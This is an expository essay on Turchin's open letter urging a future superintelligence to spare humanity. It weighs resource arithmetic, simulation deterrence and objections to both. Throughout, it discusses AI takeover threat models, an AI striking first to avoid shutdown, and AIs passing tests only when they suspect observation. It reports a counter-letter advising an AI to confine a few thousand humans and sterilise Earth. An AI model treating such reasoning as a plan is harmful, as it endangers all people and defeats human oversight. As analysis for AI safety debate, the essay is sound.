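# Turchin's "Message to Any Future AI": arguments to persuade a superintelligence to spare humanity

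## What is the "Message to Any Future AI", and whom does it address?

Alexey Turchin's *Message to any future AI* (2017) is an open letter to artificial intelligences that do not exist yet. Turchin is a Russian transhumanist, someone who hopes to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. In the letter he tries to persuade a future AI, above all one indifferent to people, not to exterminate humanity. He makes almost no appeal to morality and claims instead that, whatever the AI wants, it will get more of it by leaving humans alive.

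Turchin wrote the letter as an entry for the AI Alignment Prize, a competition for ideas on how to make AI systems do what people want. On 25 November 2017 he posted version 0.7 to LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, and he put a summary, also titled *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), on the Effective Altruism Forum. The letter was a working draft, and he asked readers to suggest further arguments, point out logical mistakes and correct his English. The fullest text is version 0.79, Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), on PhilArchive, an open-access philosophy archive.

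The structure and the main estimates stayed the same between the two versions. Turchin mostly added extensions and replies. He expanded the discussion of Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment, from a paragraph in 2017 to its own section. He also replies to Donald Hobson, a commenter who had objected that an AI that values only the real world would disregard the chance that it lives in a simulated one. He now argues that an AI will depend on human-run electricity and industry while humans can still threaten it. He also added a Reddit user's comparisons with how people treat wildlife, livestock and pets, and a one-line plea not to kill us.

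### Why write to an AI?

Turchin reasons that an AI that wants to improve itself will read what people have written about self-improving AI long before it reads about unrelated subjects such as flowers. In the literature on dangerous AI, the machine typically tricks its owners into letting it out of confinement, copies itself across the internet, and then solves protein folding to build its own infrastructure. These scenarios are meant as warnings, but Turchin worries that an immature AI might take them as a description of normal AI behaviour, or as a plan. He thinks an AI could also misread other common ideas, such as the claims that the first AI must stop all its rivals and that human consciousness is an illusion. He compares the problem to one in biosecurity, where Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley has warned that publications that make biological weapons look easy may attract terrorists to them.

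If some texts can push an AI towards takeover, others might dissuade it. In 2017 Turchin expected systems that could understand simple language and the outside world to appear between 2022 and 2024, and he thought it improbable that every development team would have accepted a proven theory of AI safety by then. A letter published on the open web needs no cooperation from developers, so it can reach a careless team's AI as well as a careful team's. Even if an AI reads the letter, however, it may not act on it.

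Turchin mainly addresses what he calls a Young AI, a system that is above human level and improving itself but is not yet a superintelligence. He considers this the most dangerous stage. A Young AI understands the world imperfectly, may be racing against other AIs, and has a motive to strike first because people may still try to switch it off. A letter might also make a difference at this stage. Turchin concedes that a superintelligence would think of all the arguments itself, but perhaps only after it had acted. One LessWrong reader asked why the letter couldn't just tell the AI that good reasons exist and let it work them out. Turchin answered that the letter condensed about a year of his thinking, which an AI a hundred times above human level might need three days to repeat. He added that even three minutes is a long time in a race with rivals.

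The message can therefore work only on an AI within a fairly narrow range of intelligence. The AI has to be clever enough to follow an argument about simulations inside simulations, but not so clever that it has already settled the question or can immediately see through the weaker arguments. Nobody knows how long an AI would stay in that range, and Turchin says that we cannot predict how fast it will grow.

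Turchin writes for an AI with an alien goal because one that already cares about people needs no persuading. He tells a benevolent AI to ignore the letter, partly because he worries that the text could do harm. An AI that came to believe it lived in a simulation might stop serving its actual creators and start serving imaginary ones. Stephen Holler, a Fordham University physicist quoted in the proto.life magazine article *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), objected that telling a benevolent AI to ignore the letter assumes an AI can tell whether it is benevolent. Turchin grants a similar point, that the letter would not sway an AI that wrongly believes itself benevolent, such as one that maximizes human smiles. He also expects it to have no effect on optimizing processes that are not agents, or on AIs designed to ignore speculative gambles.

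Turchin intends the message as a last line of defence, for use when all the others have failed and an uncontrolled AI is already running. Before that point, people can refrain from building dangerous AI, or slow down. They can solve the alignment problem and give the solution to whoever builds the first powerful system, which he calls the main and most workable approach. Failing that, they can install mechanisms to catch an AI as it turns against them, or confine it to a sealed environment. Turchin expects the message to have the smallest chance of working, but recommends it because it takes so little to try.

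### The ideas behind the arguments

The standard example of an AI with an alien goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will toward people, but in the usual story it turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, then does the same to the rest of the universe.

A paperclip maximizer's final goal is to make paperclips, which it pursues for its own sake. It also has instrumental goals, such as getting electricity and factories and ensuring its own survival, because without them there would be fewer paperclips. Turchin leaves the final goal alone and tries to show that human survival belongs among the instrumental ones. He asks the AI to be benevolent, by which he means at least keeping humans alive, preventing unbearable suffering and respecting people's wishes, whatever its motive. He notes that a maximizer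 could imitate a kind AI forever while making its paperclips in remote space, without humans ever finding out. He gives hints about what benevolence requires but deliberately doesn't define it in full, because he thinks almost all earlier definitions were flawed and a new one could be too.

Many of Turchin's arguments take the form of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal held that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief the better bet, because the possible gain is infinite. For example, suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make N paperclips, sees one chance in a thousand that killing humanity would make it lose them all, and could preserve humanity with a millionth of its resources. Killing people then reduces its expected output by N/1,000 paperclips, while sparing them reduces it by about N/1,000,000. It should therefore spare them, even though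 it is 99.9 per cent sure that killing them would go unpunished.

Turchin thinks some of the relevant probabilities are not that small. His main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If advanced civilizations run many detailed simulations of minds like ours, simulated minds will far outnumber unsimulated ones, and anyone who cannot tell which kind they are should suspect that they are simulated. Turchin argues that the same reasoning applies to AI, because later civilizations might well want to simulate the arrival of the first powerful AI. A maximizer that finds itself at that moment therefore has reason to wonder whether its factories and the humans around it are real, and whether somebody is watching how it treats the humans.

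The last idea is the acausal deal, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or enforce terms, so each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Parfit's hitchhiker is a simpler case of the same problem. A traveller is stranded in the desert without money, and a passing driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay on arrival. Once he is in town, he has no further reason to pay. If the driver can foresee this, she leaves him in the desert, so the traveller does better if he is the kind of person who pays anyway. In Turchin's version, humanity is the driver, and the maximizer, which owes its existence to humanity, is the traveller. Unlike the driver and the traveller, people today and a future AI cannot talk to each other.

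### The five types of message

Turchin counts around forty separate arguments and sorts them into five types.

1. Explanatory messages give a Young AI reasons to obey its makers, accept being switched off and improve itself slowly, all for the sake of whatever goal it already has.
2. "Easter eggs", which take their name from the hidden features that programmers leave in software, raise the suspicion that the AI is in a testing simulation, a simulated world built to see how an AI treats its creators.
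3. "Philosophical landmines" are unsolvable problems on which a hostile AI might get stuck.
4. The "great universal deal", or AI Elf, is an acausal deal in which humans create the AI and it repays them with benevolence.
5. The argument from marginal utility is that living humans are worth more to an AI, for instance as workers or as a source of information, than the atoms in their bodies.

Some of the material is very strange. The Easter eggs include suggestions that the universe may need human consciousness to exist, that souls and ghosts may be real and worth studying, that God may exist, and that UFOs may belong to aliens who would object to the destruction of the Earth. Turchin puts the probability of the claims about consciousness, souls and spirits at no more than 0.1 per cent, God at about 1 per cent and the alien visitors at below 1 per cent, and he asks human readers not to conclude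 that he believes in such things. He gives no probabilities for the landmines, which are mostly questions, such as why anything exists and whether any final goal has a point. The last landmine is "42", the answer to everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Towards the end, Turchin claims that at least one of several statements about himself is true, among them that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation. He says he is making the claim before a hacker with worse intentions does.

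Turchin keeps the weak arguments because he considers them independent of one another, so one may succeed where the rest fail. They are only partly independent. Most of the long shots depend on the AI being willing to act on remote possibilities, and an AI that isn't willing would reject them all. They may also make the letter less credible, since a reader who has just read about the ghosts has reason to trust the other arguments less.

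### Precursors

Turchin credits several people with earlier attempts and builds most on a proposal by Rolf Nelson. In 2007 Nelson publicly promised that if people ever built a Friendly AI, it would simulate rogue AIs and switch off those that destroyed humanity. A Friendly AI has human welfare among its final goals. Rogue AIs are outside human control and have no such goals. Bostrom's 2016 "Hail Mary" paper contains no message, but it has the related idea that builders would try to make their AI want to follow the lead of other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse.

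J. Storrs Hall had already written the preface to his 2007 book *Beyond AI* as an open letter urging future AIs to keep the consciences that people had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with other AIs. Turchin did not mention the preface in version 0.7, but he credits it in version 0.79, after Hall pointed it out to him. The artist George Widener makes complex pictures out of digits, which he believes only a future AI will be able to solve. He hopes such an AI will then want to keep humans alive as a source of entertainment.

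Other people have written similar letters, including *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* and *Epistle to the Successor*. Both suggest that an AI that preserves humanity may later find reasons to be glad it did.

### First reception

The letter drew some press attention. MIT Technology Review ran an item in its news digest, The Download, under the headline "Dear future AI overlords, here are some reasons not to kill us". In the 2021 proto.life feature, Paul Shepherd, founder of a company called We Build Bots, said that we should persuade humans now, so that nobody ends up bargaining with an AI. Turchin's own ranking of defences is consistent with this view.

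The letter did not win a prize. The organisers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), received over 40 entries and raised the total award from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. First prize went to Scott Garrabrant for a taxonomy of what goes wrong when a system optimizes a proxy for its real goal. The other five winners were Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld. The organisers' announcement does not explain why the other entries lost, so the result is weak evidence about the letter's merits.

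An email of 29 November 2017 from Vladimir Slepnev, one of the three organisers, is more informative. Turchin reprints it at the end of version 0.79. Slepnev found the idea of aligning an AI by writing messages to it interesting, but very hard to carry out well. He considered Nelson's deterrence the strongest idea in the entry, although he did not think Turchin's expansion of it worked. He also advised dropping the ghosts and UFOs, which are still in the 2021 text. Turchin replied that he had wanted to collect everything said on the subject and make the best message he could, even if its chances were slim.

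Slepnev also wrote that even a mildly superhuman intelligence could quickly dismiss most of the other ideas. A Young AI is by definition at least mildly superhuman, so if Slepnev is right, most of the forty arguments would fail with the reader Turchin wrote them for. The letter would then depend on the few that survive a hostile and intelligent reading.

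## Would keeping humans alive cost an AI less than it gains?

In version 0.79, Turchin writes the argument from marginal utility, that humans are worth more to an AI alive than dead, as an expected utility equation. It amounts to the following inequality:

S + H + D > R + A

The AI's reasons to keep humans alive are S, the value of satisfying whoever may be running a simulation that it lives in; H, the value of all other uses it has for humans; and D, the value of honouring a deal with its creators. Its reasons to kill them are R, the value of permanently removing the threat they pose, and A, the value of their atoms and habitat. The unit is whatever the AI wants, such as expected paperclips.

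The gain has to exceed the cost for as long as the AI exists, because humanity could die the first time it doesn't. Turchin expects both to shrink as the AI spreads through space. An AI that holds half the galaxy has little use for the Earth's atoms and little to fear from humans, but presumably it has little use for their labour either. He concludes that the gain will always exceed the cost, but he doesn't derive this, and he admits that he is comparing two very small quantities.

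### The price of a habitat

To estimate the cost, Turchin asks how much matter an AI would need to house everyone in space. He allows ten tons of material per person. For about eight billion people that makes 8×10^10 tons, or roughly 10^11. The Earth weighs 6×10^21 tons, and he takes it to be half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, which makes 1.2×10^22 tons in all. The habitat would therefore use about 10^11 / (1.2×10^22), or slightly less than 10^-11 of the total. (Turchin writes "10E-11", by which he means 10^-11.)

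The ten tons are a guess at what an AI could build. For comparison, Turchin cites the International Space Station, which he says weighs 300 tons and has a crew of six, or 50 tons per person. At that rate, eight billion people would need 4×10^11 tons, about 3×10^-11 of the available matter. Turchin asks the AI to devote one-millionth of its resources to benevolence, and even 50 tons per person would take only a thirty-thousandth of that share.

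Turchin calls this the price of human atoms, but nearly all of it comes from the habitat. By his figures, all human bodies together weigh about a billion tons, a hundredth as much as the lighter station.

The sum also prices a space station, whereas most people who hoped that an AI would spare them would hope to keep the Earth. Turchin gives masses for several options, and his total for the available matter turns them into shares:

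| What the AI keeps | Mass | Share of easily available solid matter |
|---|---|---|
| Data about humans | several milligrams | less than 10^-30 |
| A small group in a space base | several thousand tons or less | less than 10^-18 |
| Everyone, at 10 tons each | 10^11 tons | about 10^-11 |
| Everyone, at 50 tons each | 4×10^11 tons | about 3×10^-11 |
| The Earth, intact | 6×10^21 tons | about one half |

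Turchin admits that preserving the Earth is the strategy that requires the largest sacrifice from an AI in its early stages. The planet would be valuable material for a Dyson sphere, a shell around the Sun that collects its energy. He writes that the Earth is doomed if the AI is in a rush to build one, and that even a benevolent AI might be. He gives two reasons for leaving the Earth alone. Its gravity makes mining harder than in the asteroid belt, and the planet may be unusual enough to be worth keeping for the information it holds.

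The first reason only suggests that an AI would dismantle the Earth last. Turchin says that the inner asteroids and the moons of the gas planets together weigh much less than the Earth, so a large project would soon use up the easier material. The Earth would make up as little as one-millionth of an AI's resources only when the AI controlled a million times the Earth's mass, far more than all the Sun's planets contain. The AI would have to decide what to do with the Earth long before then.

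Besides matter, a habitat for eight billion people takes energy, computation and time, all in amounts that Turchin expects to be very small for a superintelligence. He concedes that human bodies may be worth more to a Young AI, as a ready supply of carbon fuel and of building material for nanomachines.

Turchin thinks it "safe to say" that humans are worth 1 per cent of all the resources available to any future AI, and maybe much more. He doesn't calculate this figure, but infers it from the number and variety of possible uses for humans. It is a billion times what he needs to justify the space station, but not enough to justify keeping the Earth intact, at least for an AI still confined to the inner solar system, where the Earth makes up half of the usable resources.

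A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that humans would argue against their own extermination whether or not their arguments were true, so an AI should treat those arguments as weak evidence. Turchin answered that one should analyse an argument before discounting it, and that an AI could discover for itself how little human atoms are worth. That is a fair defence of his calculation of what an AI would give up by sparing humans, since an AI can look up the masses of the planets, but it can't check the 1 per cent figure in the same way.

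### Uses for living humans

The most concrete benefits come during the AI's rise. People build its chips and supply its electricity, and they could look for its bugs and restart it when an attempt at self-improvement goes wrong. Turchin thinks that even an AI in the basement of a small startup would do better with its creators' help. They would connect it to the internet themselves, so they wouldn't call the police when it got online. It could also sell people treatments against ageing and get almost anything it wanted in return.

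The later uses are more speculative. An AI might value the unique information each person holds. It might also want to simulate the human past to learn how often civilizations produce AIs and what kinds they produce. This would help it explain why we see no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox) and predict which alien AIs it may meet. It might trade humans, or information about them, with those aliens, or sell them to a benevolent AI. Turchin also suggests using human brains as computers and human workers to sort garbage. He admits that nanotechnology could sort garbage more efficiently, but adds that human bodies are also a kind of nanotechnology.

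These suggestions mix two claims that a LessWrong post, *wanted the ais will need humans arguments*, separates. The first is that an AI will always need something that humans have. The second, from economics, is that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them, even if it could do without them. A party that is better at everything can still benefit from leaving some tasks to a weaker one. But if the weaker party's work is worth less than the land and energy it lives on, the stronger party does better by taking those resources. In the email that Turchin reprints, Slepnev objected that humans would have no way to pay an AI that was more efficient than they were.

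People often make the same objection by saying that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we couldn't simply take, is broadly wrong. Ants can do many things that we can't, and the main obstacle to trade is that we can barely communicate with them, whereas people and AIs can talk to each other. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, but not necessarily as soon as they become very powerful.

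In the meantime, humans and AIs may be able to trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi describes a proposal by Salib and Goldstein in which AIs still want to employ humans for jobs such as maintaining data centres. If the objection about payment is right, trade would protect humans only while those jobs exist.

Turchin promises that if the AI spares him and everyone else, he will compensate it for his atoms with paperclips or whatever else it wants. He also suggests that humanity could threaten to drop a billion-ton asteroid into the Sun, although he doesn't know how. A billion tons matches his figure for the mass of all human bodies, so losing the asteroid would cancel out what the AI gained by killing people for their atoms. But by his own figures, a billion tons is less than 10^-13 of the available matter, so the loss would hardly matter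 to the AI.

### Killing can wait

Turchin argues that an AI should wait before killing humanity, because it can still do so later but may not be able to undo it. As a self-improving AI revises its picture of the world, it may discover a use for humans that it can't yet imagine. He advises it to put off all irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself or has explored the whole universe, whichever comes first.

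This argument is stronger because a habitat would use so few of the AI's resources. Suppose an AI sees a one-in-a-million chance of finding a use for humans worth a ten-thousandth of its resources. The expected benefit is 10^-10 of its resources, about ten times what the lighter space station would use, so the AI should keep humans alive to find out whether they are useful.

Turchin uses the same point to defend his version of Pascal's wager. Critics of the original wager object that remote possibilities can cancel out, because one god might reward belief and another might punish it. Likewise, an AI may see small chances that humans will be useful and that they will rebel. Turchin replies that these chances don't balance, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a good reason, while a reason to spare them is useless once they are dead. He adds that Pascal wanted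 people to do something, while the AI only has to refrain from killing, and that it can make the risk from living humans as low as it likes.

This reply works against reasons for killing people that aren't urgent. It is much weaker against an AI's fear that people will switch it off, because an AI that is switched off may lose all its options. Sparing humanity also sometimes requires action. For example, an AI building a Dyson sphere would unintentionally kill people by blocking the Sun's light unless it changed its plans.

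The value of waiting also falls as the AI learns more. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, the 2023 letter, opens with the same argument that exterminating humanity is irreversible. One LessWrong commenter, writing as a maximizer, replied that it would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure, since this takes so few resources, but that its uncertainty would not save them for long. Turchin wants the AI to wait until it has explored the universe, but it might be sure enough about humans well before then.

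### The motive of a Young AI

R, the gain from removing human threats, is largest for a Young AI. Turchin contrasts the paperclip maximizer, which kills people for their atoms, with Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, which kills them because they might fight back. He thinks a Young AI is closer to Skynet, and that being turned off would be a billion times worse for it than going without human atoms. The habitat's small resource needs therefore help little at the most dangerous stage, because they lower A but not R.

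Turchin tries to reduce R by arguing that killing people is a poor way for an AI to stay safe. Attempting mass murder would provoke resistance and make people more likely to turn the AI off. The AI can instead cooperate with people until it has built its own nanotechnology-based infrastructure, which would make it indestructible.

In version 0.79, Turchin added an argument that an AI has no good reason to kill humans out of fear, whether or not it depends on them. While it still needs people, killing them all would cut the power to its own computers. Once it no longer needs them, it will presumably be something like a cloud of nanobots in the ocean, which even nuclear weapons could not destroy, so it has no reason to fear them. He thinks the period in which an AI no longer needs humans but they could still destroy it is very short and probably doesn't exist.

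That is the weakest step, because an AI might become independent well before it became invulnerable. Robots could run mines, factories and power stations without human help, and people could still blow them up. A counter-letter on LessWrong, written in reply to the 2023 appeal and partly addressed to the AI, raises this worry. Its author points out that even simple robots need dozens of elements and long supply chains, which human insurgents could disrupt. Humans need only clean water, shelter and food to reproduce.

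The counter-letter also warns that people might build another AI with different goals, a threat that would outlast the nanobots. An AI could probably prevent this by watching people closely and controlling what they build, so Turchin may be right that it wouldn't need to kill them. But he also asks the AI to leave people free to do what they want, which would be hard to combine with such tight control.

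### Eight billion people or a few thousand?

Most of the uses on Turchin's list don't require eight billion people. Slepnev thought humanity's intellectual value to an AI would save only a handful of us, as "lab rats". The counter-letter agrees that an AI might have reasons to keep some humans, since it might find a use for them later, discover that it had misunderstood its own goals, or want to study dreams and hallucinations. But a few thousand humans would be enough, just as conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion of them.

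The counter-letter recommends keeping those few thousand in an O'Neill cylinder, a large rotating space habitat, where the AI could turn off the life support if they caused trouble. It says the AI should then sterilize the Earth so that nobody left there could build a rival. The author hopes for mercy, but thinks a species that treats animals as we do has no right to expect it. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, also sees one slim chance for humans to survive alongside an AI devoted to a single task. The AI might keep them as caretakers, to serve as its last line of defence.

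Turchin's calculation of the matter needed to keep humans alive gives only a partial answer. A base for a small group is more than ten million times lighter than a station for everyone, so a maximizer would build only the base unless the remaining people were worth something to it. They would not have to be worth much, because at ten tons each, they would each take less than 10^-21 of the available matter. Turchin can reply that everyone holds unique information and that the AI can't know in advance which of it will matter.

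It is less clear that the AI must keep that information in living people. Under *wanted the ais will need humans arguments*, one commenter claimed that many kinds of superintelligence would preserve humans as objects of study, perhaps for billions of years, because human history offers clues about aliens. Others replied that a single generation would supply more than enough data, and that an AI could learn more about alien AIs by studying other AIs. Even if there were always more to learn from humans, studying them would have to be the best use of the AI's resources.

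Turchin concedes that an AI could store human DNA and history for billions of years and bring people back when it needed them. If it has to kill humanity, he asks it to do so as late as possible and reversibly, by freezing or scanning people's brains first. These concessions weaken the argument from irreversibility, because an AI that can restore people loses less by killing them. But he warns that reconstructing people could be almost impossible without such records, so a Young AI that could not yet scan eight billion brains would still have a reason to wait.

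An AI that wanted to satisfy the owners of a simulation (S) or honour a deal with its creators (D) would presumably have to keep most people alive. H may justify keeping only a small colony or an archive, which leaves S and D as the arguments for sparing humanity as a whole.

### Would the survivors have lives worth living?

Turchin's minimum standard of benevolence requires more than keeping people alive. The AI should also make cures for ageing and disease available, never rewrite anyone's mind against their will, and create a world that most people now alive would agree is good and "not hell". An AI that kept humans only because they were useful might have no reason to meet this standard. One LessWrong commenter worried that such appeals replace the risk of extinction with an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a vast scale. Another pointed out that accurate simulations of history would contain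 many short, miserable lives.

Turchin replies that a paperclip maximizer has few reasons to torture anybody. If it keeps humans so that it can trade with aliens or the owners of a simulation, mistreating the humans would ruin the trade. Torture might help it blackmail a benevolent AI, but only if one is likely to exist. He also counts unbearable suffering as irreversible, since nobody can change the past. He accepts that an AI with a faulty version of benevolence could still cause such suffering.

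*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues, more hopefully, that a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity has no reason to give people worse conditions than the resources it has set aside allow. That seems right where good conditions require no extra resources, but it doesn't hold where the AI's purpose requires bad conditions, such as faithfully simulating a famine.

Freedom to have children raises a further difficulty, which the counter-letter also mentions. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, the share of the AI's present resources needed to house it would rise from 10^-11 to 10^-6 in about 1,150 years. Turchin wants the resources given to humanity to grow with the AI, but an AI that cannot expand faster than light could not keep up with exponential population growth forever. Eventually it would have to limit births or use more resources for humans than he asks.

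The counter-letter predicts that the captive humans would be unhappy for a few generations, and treats this as the plan's only real drawback. Of the uses that Turchin lists, trade gives an AI the clearest reason to treat people well, since the AI could get data, brain tissue and some kinds of labour from prisoners.

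## Would an AI spare humans because it might be in a simulation?

An AI that needed humans only for work or study might keep just a few thousand of them. If it suspected that someone was testing how it treated its creators, it would have a reason to spare everyone. Turchin tries to raise that suspicion, partly by extending Nelson's deterrence argument.

### How the argument runs

Turchin starts from Bostrom's simulation argument. Because a simulated world takes fewer resources to create than a real one, he concludes that most Young AIs in the universe are probably simulated. A Young AI therefore doesn't know which of several indistinguishable situations it is in, a state called indexical uncertainty.

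The simulation might have nothing to do with the AI, so Turchin next argues that it is probably a test of the AI. He suspects that many simulators would model one central character in detail and everyone else roughly. An AI that notices its own complex thoughts would have reason to think that it is the central character and that the simulators are interested in its behaviour rather than, say, bird populations.

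Turchin then gives several reasons why the simulation's creators might care how the AI treats humans. A self-improving AI would test new versions of itself in simulations and delete any that turned on their makers. Humans are weak compared with an AI, so its treatment of them shows how it behaves when nobody can force it to cooperate. An AI studying how civilizations create AIs might also stop any simulation that went wrong, and he thinks covering the universe with paperclips would count as going wrong.

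The example of the self-improving AI is less helpful than it looks, because a paperclip maximizer would want its successor to be loyal to paperclips and would have little reason to care about the simulated humans. Turchin answers that only a general disposition to treat one's creators well, whoever they are, guarantees that the successor won't betray its maker.

Turchin puts the probability that the AI is in a simulation at 0.5, the probability that the simulation is testing its behaviour at 0.1, and the probability that the test is mainly about violence towards its creators at 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.005. He calls this a minimum, but he bases only the first figure on an argument about numbers of observers, and the other two are guesses.

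### What the 5,000-fold margin assumes

Turchin asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on benevolence. He compares this with a 0.5 per cent chance that the testers will switch the AI off, and calculates that the AI gains at least 5,000 times what it spends (0.005 / 0.000001).

The comparison assumes that an AI has as much to lose in a simulation as it has to gain in reality. It may have much less to lose, because the testers may intend to end the simulation soon anyway, or because the AI cares less about simulated paperclips than about real ones. For example, if everything the AI could achieve in reality is worth 1 and what it can lose in a simulation is worth 0.0001, the expected loss from killing humans is 0.005 × 0.0001 = 5×10^-7. That is half of what the AI would give up by sparing humans, so the argument fails. The loss from killing humans equals the loss from sparing them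 when the AI's stake in the simulation is one five-thousandth of its stake in reality.

The argument would work if sparing humans took fewer resources. If the testers were satisfied with the lighter space station, which takes about 10^-11 of the easily available matter, the same expected loss would be 50,000 times what the AI gives up. But if the AI has no stake in what happens in a simulation, the argument fails however few resources sparing humans takes.

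### Hobson's objection

Donald Hobson objects that an AI valuing only the real world will act as if it is real, even if it thinks it probably isn't.

Turchin replies that an AI in the real world may have observers too. Aliens, or a second AI that people have built in secret, might see how the first AI treated its creators and refuse to deal with it later. Aliens might also be keeping the Earth as a kind of zoo. These possibilities give the AI a reason to protect its reputation, but they don't involve simulations, and the estimate of 0.005 doesn't cover them. Turchin also suggests that there may be no outside world, only simulations that run by the laws of nature without a host, in which case an AI that ignored simulations would be ignoring everything.

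Turchin's most useful reply is that developers may test an AI in a simulated world before releasing a copy into the real one. An AI that fails the test will never reach the world it cares about, so even Hobson's AI has a reason to pass. The AI loses that reason once it believes it is in the real world. Turchin answers that testers could deceive it about its age and powers, so an AI that seemed to fill a galaxy might still be in a test. But the larger and older the AI seems to be, the more elaborate a deception it has to believe in.

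### Nelson's deterrence

Nelson's 2007 proposal gives the AI a specific reason to expect a test. He imagined a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places, and is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it. He promised that if people built a Friendly AI instead, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI with the same goals, beliefs and observations. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished C. If it became friendly and found a harmless way to calculate C, he would let it finish. The real rogue AI will have read this promise on the internet, and it can't be sure it isn't the copy.

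Nelson avoids Hobson's objection by making the AI's goal a calculation, which gives the same answer inside a simulation as outside it. An AI that wants real paperclips is harder to deter.

In his 2007 blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had already discussed a similar case with humans. In Elga's story, Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

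A draft on the same blog gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob builds an AI. Alice would build a Friendly AI, and Bob would build a rogue one by mistake. Before the toss, Alice announces that her AI will run Bob's in a simulation and switch it off unless it treats people well. Nelson sets the rogue AI's reward at 1 if it takes over without regard for people, and at 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonably free. It should therefore leave them free if it thinks the chance that Alice won is greater than one in a thousand. Alice's announcement gives it a reason to do so only because she could have won the toss.

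Turchin wants to run the test on a much larger scale. He asks any Friendly AI that controls a galaxy to simulate every plausible kind of rogue AI billions of times, so that the copies outnumber the originals. He expects the Friendly AI to win this contest of numbers because human welfare is its main goal, whereas a rogue AI can avoid the contest by giving up a millionth of its resources. He also demands more of the rogue AI than Nelson did, since it must behave in every way like a benevolent AI, not merely let humanity live.

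Turchin thought Nelson's promise was weak because a rogue AI might not believe that people would ever have a Friendly AI to carry it out. In his version, a Friendly AI anywhere in the universe could carry out the promise. Rogue AIs that imitate Friendly ones might also run the simulated tests, so the practice could spread by itself. But an AI built by aliens would have to simulate something close to our rogue AI without knowing about us, and it would have to care what happened to the humans.

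Turchin also leaves the number of simulation levels uncertain. An AI in a Chinese laboratory might really be an American AI in a simulated China, and that simulation might be inside another one. If the AI broke out of the first level, it couldn't tell whether it had reached reality or a second level, with observers watching from a third. He thinks publicly announcing this possibility is enough, even if nobody builds any of the levels. But an announcement would have little effect if the AI knew its makers lacked the computing power for such simulations.

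### Why would a tester leave hints?

Turchin presents the letter itself as an Easter egg, a hint from the owners of the simulation, who might have put the idea into his head. He also lists coincidences that he considers suggestive. For instance, the Sun and the Moon look the same size from Earth, and the Chelyabinsk meteorite fell on the day in 2013 when an unrelated asteroid made its closest approach.

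A LessWrong commenter asked why testers would leave any hints, since testers want to know how an AI acts when it can't tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI that saw hints might learn to behave well only when hints were present, which would be disastrous in the real world. Turchin replied that the hints should be just strong enough to create doubt. In the 2021 version, he compares this to the religious idea that God gives people enough evidence to make faith possible, but not enough to make it unnecessary.

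The commenter has the stronger argument. If careful testers would avoid hints, then an apparent hint is, if anything, evidence that there is no careful tester. Turchin's better answer was to fall back on Nelson's deterrence, which doesn't need hints. The AI would learn about the promise as an ordinary historical fact, which would look the same in reality and in a faithful simulation.

### Could a rogue AI run simulations of its own?

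Another LessWrong commenter asked whether a rogue AI could simulate Friendly AIs in return, so that they too would doubt whether they were real. Turchin answered that the rogue AI would need the energy of a million galaxies to do this to an AI the size of one galaxy, so housing humanity would take far less energy. It would also have to simulate humans and a benevolent AI to look after them, which he thought would not be such a bad outcome.

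A rogue AI might do better to take over the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy succeed. A Young AI that intended to do this could suspect that it was one of these copies and had nothing to fear. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a later defence of deterrence, David Matolcsi admits that he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. He thinks such an AI should still spare humans, because this takes few resources and improves its prospects if humans are running the simulation after all.

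Turchin warned that a war of simulations might escalate, with rogue AIs torturing humans to gain an advantage over a benevolent AI. He could only hope that all sides would find that benevolence takes fewer resources. His letter makes escalation more likely, because it threatens AIs that fail the test with a "personal hell" and asks Friendly AIs to punish them. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson pointed out that an AI might have a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. Nelson's original promise was milder than Turchin's, since the simulated copy would lose only the chance to finish its calculation.

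### Soares, Matolcsi and the odds of success

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares argued against the belief that advanced AIs would be friendly for game-theoretic reasons, so that even a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars. He accepted that some copies of us are in simulations, but saw no particular reason to think the simulators would reward a maximizer for being nice to us. He also argued that people could not get half the universe from an AI by offering its simulated copies less than half.

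Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a Friendly AI and spreads through space, it should simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations need only be good enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over. To pass, the AI must change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do so before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, it gets ten planets in the real universe; if it fails, it can expect at most a server to run on.

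This answers Hobson's objection, since good behaviour in the simulation earns the AI real planets. The change to the AI's code also matters, because without it a real AI could stop being kind once it had explored enough of the universe to be sure that nobody was simulating it.

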